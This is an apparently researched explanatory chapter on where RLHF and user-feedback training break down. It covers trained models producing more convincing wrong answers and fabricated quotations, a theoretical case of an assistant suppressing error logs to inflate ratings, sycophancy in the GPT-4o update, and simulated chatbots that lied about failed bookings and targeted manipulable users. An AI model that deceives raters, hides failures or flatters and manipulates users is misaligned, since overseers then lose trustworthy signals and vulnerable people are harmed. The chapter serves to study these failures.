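In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish it in that time. The right answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

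In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, the team paid people more for correct judgements and didn't tell them which version of the model had produced an output.

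For the reading task, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO against two reward models in turn. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so it rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. In a pilot study, people had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple. This artificial reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

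The table shows the results. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
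| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after the model was trained, but the outputs were correct hardly more often. With the first reward, raters made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random. They put in no less effort after training, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

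Before training, the errors in the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot, for instance because it defended one answer and then the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests. One of these programs passed all four tests its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. It would have passed four tests drawn at random from the benchmark about 0.5% of the time.

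Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness. These models gave more correct outputs, and raters' acceptance of wrong ones rose much less, so the flawed rewards had caused most of that rise. But raters' overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the new reward did nothing to improve the model's explanations, so its arguments often left raters unsure. A developer who relied on approval alone could have preferred the models that were wrong more often.

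### A dispute about the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the experiment's code. During training for the reading task, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which removed the information the policy needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models didn't see the passage at all, so they had no way to recognise the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

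They then repeated the training against the Chatbot Arena reward with a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but cut the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study, so it isn't known whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes would fool people more often than its earlier ones.

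The programming task had similar but milder faults. The software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

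In a reply included in the same post, the original team argues that many companies also have to cut long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated raters who can't check a long article in the time they have. The second point is partly convincing, because a reward model without the passage can only score an argument by whether it sounds right, and a hurried rater is in much the same position. The experiment is decent evidence that training on such judgements makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

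The original experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the policy can usually find the right answer and raters can sometimes recognise it. The rerun suggests that in that setting a policy may earn more reward by being right. Chandna and colleagues still think the danger is real, especially for future models, but they think the published figures exaggerate it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language can increase together. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% rise. On one of the study's three tests, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and "paltering" (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

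### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater with unlimited time and skill can still give wrong ratings if she doesn't see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does in that case. In one example, an AI assistant installs software while the rater sees only a log of messages.

Let *G* be the true value of what the assistant did. Let *G*_obs be the value the rater would give it, based on what she sees and what she believes about the rest. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF trains the policy to make the average of *G*_obs as high as possible. The two values are related by

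$$G_{\text{obs}}=G+E^{+}-E^{-}$$

where *E*⁺ is the amount by which the rater overestimates the work and *E*⁻ the amount by which she underestimates it. At least one of them is always zero.

If the policy that looks best to the rater isn't the best policy, it has a higher average *G*_obs than the best policy but a lower average *G*, so its average *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be higher. This can happen only if the rater overestimates it more than the best policy, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the policy gives the rater too favourable a picture, and the second overjustification, because the policy gives up some real value to make a good impression. Their theorem states that at least one of the two must occur if the same events always look the same to the rater.

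Both failures can arise in one example, adapted from theirs. The assistant has installed some graphics drivers and can now stop or try to install a second package, CUDA. Stopping is worth 0, a failed installation that shows up in the log is worth −5, and a failed installation whose error message the assistant has suppressed is worth −6. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped or hidden a failure.

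Suppose the rater thinks these two explanations are equally likely. She then values a log with no mention of CUDA at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3, so she prefers it to a log with a visible error, which she values at −5. If the assistant has hidden a failure, the log's true value is −6, and she has overestimated it by 3. Training on her choices teaches the policy to suppress error messages. She would prefer the visible error only if she thought a hidden failure was more than 5/6 (about 83%) likely.

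But a more suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose she thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely, and the installation has only a 10% chance of working, so the assistant ought to stop. If it stops, she values the log at 0.9 × (−6) = −5.4, even though the assistant has hidden nothing. Failures lower the value of an openly logged attempt by only 4.5 on average, so she still prefers the attempt. The policy therefore learns to make a nearly hopeless attempt to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

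DPO has the same weakness, because it learns from the same choices. A developer could try to correct for what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues did this in four simulated cases, using an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, one by luck, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. With real raters, a developer would have to estimate those beliefs, and even perfect knowledge of them may not be enough. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the developer cannot learn from any number of comparisons how the rater values each case.

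The theory assumes a single rater with fixed values, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, given her beliefs. It shows which failures to expect when she cannot see everything, but not how common or serious they are in practice. The simplest remedy is to show raters more, as the researchers did with the white lines. But an assistant's full log may run to thousands of lines, more than a rater has time to read.

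### Longer tasks and more persuasive models

Models can now complete tasks that would take a person far longer than a rater usually has to judge the result. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model is expected to complete half the time. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

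The rater of Google's products described earlier had ten minutes per task. If checking 16 hours of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a rater would need 96 minutes for each response and more than three hours to compare two. At Project Lily's rate of pay, one comparison would cost $160 in wages, over 100 times the earlier estimate for ordinary chat responses, and 10,000 comparisons would cost $1.6 million.

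Time horizons are a rough guide to the difficulty of checking. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its time estimates are for people new to the project, so a rater who knows the code well may need less time. METR also chose tasks that a program can score, so nobody has to read 16 hours' worth of work to see whether the model succeeded, although people do review runs in which the model may have cheated.

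More skilled raters would help, but it is unclear how much. In Hosking and colleagues' study of tone, the researchers' careful checks found many more errors than the crowdworkers did. Wen and colleagues hired 20 people to rate programs and kept the 10 who showed no sign of cheating or carelessness in a training round, yet those 10 still accepted almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF. The study didn't compare raters of different ability. Specialists can also disagree about what counts as a good answer, as the two anti-money-laundering practitioners did.

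Raters may also have to resist a persuasive model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy issues with either an AI model or a human persuader, and measured how far their opinions moved. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

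Much of the advantage seems to come from how much information the models supply. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade, and they measured opinions and donations, not how accurately people judge a response. Their results therefore don't show that raters will misjudge a persuasive model's work. But a rater with three minutes to check a long argument faces a similarly large number of claims. Limiting response length might help her check them, though the study didn't test this.

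### When checking is easier than doing

The case for RLHF depends on work being easier to judge than to produce, and for some tasks it is much easier. The researchers who used human feedback to train the simulated robot to do a backflip also spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, but training on that rule produced a less elegant backflip. Anyone can recognise a backflip because the whole performance is visible and takes a few seconds.

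Some answers are also quick to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes a moment. The same is true of a completed sudoku, a quotation with a page reference, or a mathematical proof written so that a computer can verify each step. In these cases, the rater doesn't need to be as capable as the model, and a more capable model doesn't make her job harder.

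Checking is much harder when a claim covers many cases. One failed test shows that a program is wrong, but a program can pass a few tests and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues' policy learned to pass the simple tests that people tend to write. Harder tests that the policy can't predict would catch more of its errors, but writing them can take as much skill as writing the program.

A rater can quickly check a sentence in a summary against the page it came from, but to find out whether the summary leaves out something important, she has to read the whole document. Other work can't be checked at all when the rater sees it. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, so a rater who has to choose today can judge only how sensible it sounds.

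Most real tasks combine parts that are easy to check with parts that are not. In software, tests can show whether a button works, but not whether another programmer will be able to maintain the code. METR reports that AI agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Because developers can leave the easily tested parts to programs, human raters increasingly have to judge the parts that are hardest to check. AI systems that point out possible flaws, covered in a later section, could make this easier.

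## Collecting new judgements while training runs

As training changes a policy, its responses become unlike those that raters compared, so the reward model has to score kinds of text it wasn't trained on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the data.

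New comparisons can correct this. In the earlier example, a reward model gave its top score to a kind of nonsense that made up one in 1,000 of the original policy's responses. When the developer kept only the highest-scoring of every 1,000 responses, nonsense made up about 63% of the output. A batch of 1,000 comparisons from the original policy would contain only about two nonsense responses, too few for the reward model to learn much from. If raters instead compare 1,000 pairs of the selected responses, about 465 pairs will contain one nonsense response and one sensible one, giving the next reward model plenty of evidence against the nonsense.

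### A repeated round and its cost

Bai and colleagues call this procedure iterated online RLHF. It repeats five steps:

1. Train the best policy possible against the current reward model.
2. Sample pairs of responses from that policy. Reinforcement learning makes responses less varied, so Bai and colleagues sampled from several versions of the policy at once.
3. Have raters compare the pairs.
4. Add the new comparisons to the old ones and fit a new reward model to the whole set.
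5. Train a new policy against it, and return to step 2.

People probably cause more of the delay than computers do. According to Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), training the 70-billion-parameter chat model with PPO took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours, while the comparisons arrived once a week. On the $500,000, six-week contract that Lambert describes, each weekly batch costs about $83,000. He adds that developers have to book raters for mathematics or programming weeks ahead and can't always postpone the work if the new policy isn't ready.

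Rounds can be much shorter when judgements are quick. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues spent three to five seconds on each pair. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

### Asking throughout training or only at the start

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model at the same time, while people compared clips of the policy's latest behaviour. The reward model learned from those comparisons. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy. People made the rest at a falling rate, which halved after the first two million time steps. For the Atari games, the reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips would not outweigh new ones.

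To test whether this timing mattered, the researchers trained other policies on comparisons collected only at the beginning of training, 700 for each robot task and 5,000 for each game. A program labelled the comparisons using the task's real scoring rule, so the labels contained no rater mistakes.

The reward models trained on early clips alone performed poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably taught the reward model a lot about missing the ball and little about beating the opponent. More careful judgements of those clips would not have helped, because the reward model needed clips of better play.

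The timing was harder to control with real raters because they worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate their comparisons on a narrow part of the game. Progress on one of the robot tasks was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the usual schedule.

### Weekly retraining of chat models

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons of the retrained models' responses. Raters preferred the resulting model to one trained without this data. But the preferred model had also learned from about 20% more comparisons, with better training settings.

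The team therefore ran a fairer test on two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's data came entirely from the initial model, while the other's came in equal parts from the initial model, best-of-*n* sampling and the weekly retrained policies. Raters clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain did not depend on having more data. But the test can't separate the effect of weekly retraining from that of best-of-*n* sampling. Bai and colleagues also think their raters probably got better during the project, which would have improved the later comparisons regardless of the sampling or retraining.

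Each round is harder than the last because better responses are more difficult to tell apart. The final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the time for the initial model's responses, 70% for those from best-of-*n* sampling, and 67% for those from the retrained policies. Raters also still judged the policies to be worse than the reward models predicted.

For Llama 2, Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons, in 14 batches according to Lambert, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new version, the team gathered comparisons of the latest model's responses, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them. At the 50 cents to $1.40 per comparison estimated earlier, wages for all the comparisons would total $0.7 million to $2 million.

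Relying too heavily on recent responses caused a different problem. The early versions learned by imitating the highest-scoring of several sampled responses. The third version learned only from the second version's responses and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then trained on the best responses from all earlier versions. *Llama 2* reports that this solved the problem, but gives no figures. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing this kind of training, notes that outsiders lack full access to the data and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results.

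In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF with a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. In each round, the model judged pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and a little remained after the fourth. Rater error can't explain the remaining overoptimisation, because the gold model's labels defined the true reward.

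Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest batch. Starting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The policies had 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

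### New responses with a fixed reward model

Because human raters can't judge new responses after every update, many recent experiments refresh only the responses and use an existing reward model to choose the better ones. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how often the responses need to be refreshed. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. In the offline version, the model wrote all its training responses before training began. In the online version, it wrote new ones after every update. Intermediate versions refreshed the responses less often.

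The table shows how often AI judges preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and how many problems the model solved on Math500, a mathematics test. The mathematics part of training needed no reward model because a program checked the answers.

| When the model wrote training responses | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 judge (%) | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge (%) | Math500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
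| No further training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 47.4 |
| Once, at the start (offline) | 53.2 | 38.3 | 53.7 |
| Every 100 updates | Not reported | Not reported | 58.9 |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | Not tested |
| After every update (online) | 83.1 | 60.1 | 58.7 |

Online training beat offline training by 30 points with one judge and 22 with the other, but by only 5 points in mathematics. Refreshing the responses every five or ten updates worked about as well as refreshing them after every update. Refreshing them every 100 updates was enough in mathematics, but training for the chat task was too unstable at that interval.

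The mathematics result is the cleaner evidence, because the policy could not gain by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. In the chat task, the policy seemed to exploit the reward model's bias towards long responses, as its responses grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this effect by choosing the version of the model with the highest reward after correcting for length.

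*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the advantage of online training. Comparisons are most informative when the responses resemble those the best policy would give. If each batch is large enough, each update moves the policy closer to the best one, so the next batch is more informative. Under the paper's assumptions, the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while a method that can use only the initial policy's responses improves more slowly. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy has a simple mathematical form, so it doesn't cover judges with a systematic bias.

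Such a bias can reverse the result. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 on the study's scale, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it throughout. The paper attributes this difference to online training repeatedly optimising against the reward model's live scores, which amplified its biases, whereas offline training used the scores once, to label a fixed dataset. New responses expose a reward model's errors, but unless someone corrects those errors, the policy has more opportunities to exploit them.

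Online preference training is also limited even when the judge is perfect. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that it can only work with responses the model produces, so extra rounds don't help if the model never gives the response raters would want.

### Teaching a system while it acts

Some methods have a person teach the system as it acts, rather than collecting judgements in separate rounds. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone published in 2009, a trainer watches and signals approval or disapproval. The system treats this signal as a judgement of the action itself, learns to predict it for each action, and chooses the action with the highest prediction.

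MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that the signal also depends on how well the learner is already doing. Their method, COACH, therefore treats it as a judgement of the action relative to the learner's current behaviour:

$$\text{signal}\approx\text{value of the action}-\text{average value of what the learner now does}$$

Suppose a robot is learning to fetch a ball, and walking to the ball without picking it up is worth 5. While the robot mostly stands still, its behaviour is worth 1 on average, so the trainer gives the walk +4. Later the robot usually brings the ball back and its average is 9, so the same walk gets −4. COACH treats each signal as a comparison with the robot's average at the time, so the two are consistent. A system that treated them as fixed judgements would average them to zero, as if the trainer didn't care whether the robot walked to the ball.

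Ratings of chatbots could shift in the same way. A rater used to weak models might give a response 6 out of 7, then give a similar one 4 after a month with a better model. Comparisons should shift less, because she applies the same standard to both responses, but they may still shift somewhat. When Bai and colleagues' raters compared some early models, the gaps between the models were smaller than in a previous experiment. The team thought the main cause was a change in how the models picked words, but suggested that the raters' expectations might also have risen, since they had mostly been working with better models.

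Live teaching also takes a lot of the trainer's time. Christiano and colleagues note that in COACH the system learns only while a trainer is giving feedback, which seems impractical for Atari games that take thousands of hours of practice. TAMER learns a model of the trainer's signals, but the researchers say its tasks were much simpler and could be learned relatively quickly.

### Correcting robots by hand

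Live teaching is more practical for a robot that can learn a task in an hour or two. Besides approving or disapproving, the teacher can take the controls and show the robot what to do.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind called HIL-SERL. An operator first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises while the operator watches and takes over when necessary, using a device like a three-dimensional computer mouse. The robot learns from the demonstrations, the corrections and its own attempts. A classifier trained in advance labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the robot receives a reward only for success.

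The tasks included assembling parts of a computer motherboard, fitting a timing belt with two arms, and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded nearly every time on almost all of them. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots that only imitated the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast. They also completed almost every task faster than people could. A robot that only copied its operator would be unlikely to do that, but these robots could also learn from which of their own attempts succeeded.

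Two papers from 2026 report improvements on HIL-SERL. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) presents PACT, which uses preference information to correct short segments of the robot's behaviour. PACT raised the average success rate from 58.0% to 82.5% and cut the average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. The operator controlled the robot for 32.3% of its steps, down from 47.1%, which is roughly 20 minutes of hands-on work per task instead of 38. Someone still has to watch the robot the rest of the time. On the hardest task, an assembly, PACT succeeded 62.5% of the time after 122 minutes of training, compared with 10.0% after 140 minutes for HIL-SERL.

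*Res-HIL* (2026) starts from a pretrained policy and uses human interventions to improve it. After ten minutes of practice, it succeeded 100% of the time at an easy task, putting a peg in a hole, and 92% of the time at one of two cable-handling tasks. In the same time, HIL-SERL reached 90%, 30% and 10% on three insertion tasks and 0% on both cable tasks. With longer training, it reached 100%, 94% and 84% on the insertion tasks but still failed at both cable tasks. The ten minutes do not include the time it took to prepare Res-HIL's pretrained policy.

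HIL-SERL performed much better in its creators' tests than in either of these papers. The tasks differed, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. The studies are good evidence that live correction can teach a robot a particular task quickly, but a method's success rate on one set of tasks is a poor predictor of its success rate on another.

Unlike a comparison, a correction also requires a person who can do the task, at least slowly.

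### Errors that return in every round

New comparisons help with responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model but easy for raters to judge, such as the nonsense in the first example. They don't correct a mistake that raters make every time, and repeated rounds can make the effect of that mistake worse.

In the earlier example, raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, which multiplies the odds of a long response by 2.25 when β is 0.5. If they do this in every round, a policy that starts out writing long and short responses equally often will write long ones 69% of the time after one round. If each later round starts from the previous round's policy and measures the KL penalty from there, the odds grow by the same factor each time, and after four rounds the policy writes long responses 96% of the time. If every round starts from the original policy instead,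 the figure stays at 69%.

Raters may stop responses from growing ever longer. Once responses become tiresomely long, raters may begin to prefer shorter ones, and the next reward model will learn this preference from the new comparisons. This works only if the fault becomes noticeable as it grows.

Collecting new judgements during training doesn't fix every fault. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful", but the raters often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A dead link looks like a useful source until somebody clicks on it. If raters don't click, they will favour such links again in each new batch, however recent the responses are. A program that tests every link before the rater chooses would do more to fix this than another week of comparisons.

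## Learning from the users of a deployed system

A user who needs the information behind a web link will probably click on it and find out if it is dead. Users also know what they meant by a question, whereas a paid rater has to guess, and users far outnumber paid raters. The code editor Cursor handles over 400 million requests for suggestions a day, and its users accept or reject the suggestions it shows as they work.

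Users aren't given rating instructions, and most of them give no feedback. People who use Meta's chatbot leave a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Suppose 5% of delighted users leave a heart and nobody else does. A response that delights 10% of its readers and fails the other 90% then gets five hearts per 1,000 readers, while one that solves everyone's problem but delights only 2% gets one heart per 1,000.

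The mix of people who respond can also change. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies votes on conversations with Claude and points out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users may send fewer complaints about those mistakes. Votes on conversations about personal troubles would then make up a larger share of the total, even if such conversations were no more common.

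### How each signal becomes a reward

A user normally sees only one response to a prompt, so the Bradley–Terry model, which compares pairs of responses, does not apply directly. Developers instead need to score each response by what the user does next.

| Signal | Possible reward | What else can produce the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Vote or emoji | The predicted chance of a positive reaction | A cheerful tone, or agreement with the user |
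| Accepted suggestion | Points for acceptance, a penalty for rejection | Plausible code that the user barely read |
| Edit | Points for text or code that the user keeps | A fault that nobody has found yet |
| Repeated question or complaint | A penalty for the response before it | A user who changed her mind |
| Continued use | Points if the user comes back | Habit, or the lack of an alternative |

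A user's return to a chatbot is the hardest signal to use, because it may follow dozens of responses and does not show which of them were good.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on heart reactions from users of Meta's chatbot. They chose hearts because these were clearly positive, plentiful, and linked to continued use. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up votes was linked to 5% higher odds.

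The training had four steps:

1. The team collected a million responses with the conversations that led up to them. It raised the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10%, so that the reward model would see enough of them.
2. It trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a response would get a heart. A response without one counted as a negative example, although most satisfied users leave no heart.
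3. It combined this reward model with two others, for helpfulness and safety, trained on the judgements of expert raters. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.
4. It trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against all three, repeatedly learning from the best of four responses.

The team then assigned real users at random to the three resulting models, with at least a million prompts for each.

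| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The model with the largest weight earned 28% more hearts, with a margin of error from about 19% to 37%. The model with the smaller weight earned 9.7% more, with a margin from 1% to 19%. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent and one person may have sent many.

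As hearts rose, safety and helpfulness scores fell. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones and sometimes marked down appropriate refusals. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The policy exploited the reward by learning to say goodbye early. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the larger weight sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. This is causal Goodhart in the classification described earlier, because farewells are correlated with good conversations but don't cause them. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted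 hearts only when a response also scores well for helpfulness, but they did not test this.

Before this training, the reward model had looked excellent because its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. None of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

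The link between hearts and continued use is weaker support than it seems, because people who like the chatbot may both leave more hearts and stay longer. Even if leaving hearts did make people stay, the larger gain in hearts was only 0.028 percentage points. If the first-day figures also count hearts as a share of messages, a gain of that size would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

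The best-known failure of training on user feedback happened at OpenAI, which published two accounts of it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days, and a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. An update to GPT-4o, a model people used in ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

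Individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest response 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each raise the flattering one's relative score by 0.2. With any one or two of these changes, the honest response still scores higher. With all three, the flattering response scores 0.1 higher, and training pushes the policy towards it.

The update generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

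OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results against a few people's unease, and it released the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The choice is easier to understand given that, according to the newsletter Interconnects, such a review involves hundreds of signals and models often seem strange during development, so relying on a tester's impression feels risky. But the trial was a poor check on the new reward, because it measured votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a model trained partly to earn votes was likely to do well on those measures.

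The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

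OpenAI then promised several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the user trial looks good.
- Release checks include tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision, and some users may be able to try a model early and comment on it.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and describes their known limitations.
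- Training gives much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Only the first account mentions this, and it does not explain how OpenAI would measure it.

The two accounts differ in how much of the problem they attribute to the votes. The first says that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback. The second gives only an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed, and adds that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy the votes caused.

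It is also unclear how new the use of votes was. The first account describes them as an established way of teaching models, while the second describes an additional reward. Ryan Lowe, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT, took this to mean that OpenAI had added such a reward for the first time. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, he wrote that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer could still use thumbs-down votes to find faults without rewarding the model for praise.

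### Training against simulated approval

It would be unethical to repeat the GPT-4o episode on vulnerable people to see how far it would go. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models in place of human users. They trained small chatbots with a version of KTO, a method that learns from individual responses marked good or bad. After each round of conversations with the simulated users, they trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated ones and used the updated chatbot in the next round.

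The chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, began with almost no bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, it had learned a different harmful strategy for each kind of conversation:

- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs, it encouraged them.
- When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
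- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed with even their most extreme views.

These results depend on how the team designed the simulated users. In the third case, users who took the harmful action enjoyed it and gave higher ratings, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They therefore ran a second experiment on the therapy-style conversations, in which only some users rewarded bad advice and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while treating nearly everyone else properly.

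The arithmetic of the reward explains this. Suppose encouraging a bad habit earns 1 point from a user who can be manipulated and −1 from anyone else, and sound advice earns the reverse. If 2% of users can be manipulated, a policy that always gives sound advice averages 0.96, and one that always encourages the habit averages −0.96. A policy that tells the two groups apart averages 1, a gain of only 0.04 over always giving sound advice. But bad advice still earns 2 more points than sound advice from each manipulable user, however rare such users are, and training can change the responses to them without changing the responses to everyone else.

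It also explains why average scores can miss the problem. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even when every user in training was manipulable. When 2% of users were manipulable, the tests showed no difference from the original model.

Paid raters are less exposed to this danger. The policy usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user reveals a good deal about herself in the conversation, which the policy can learn to exploit.

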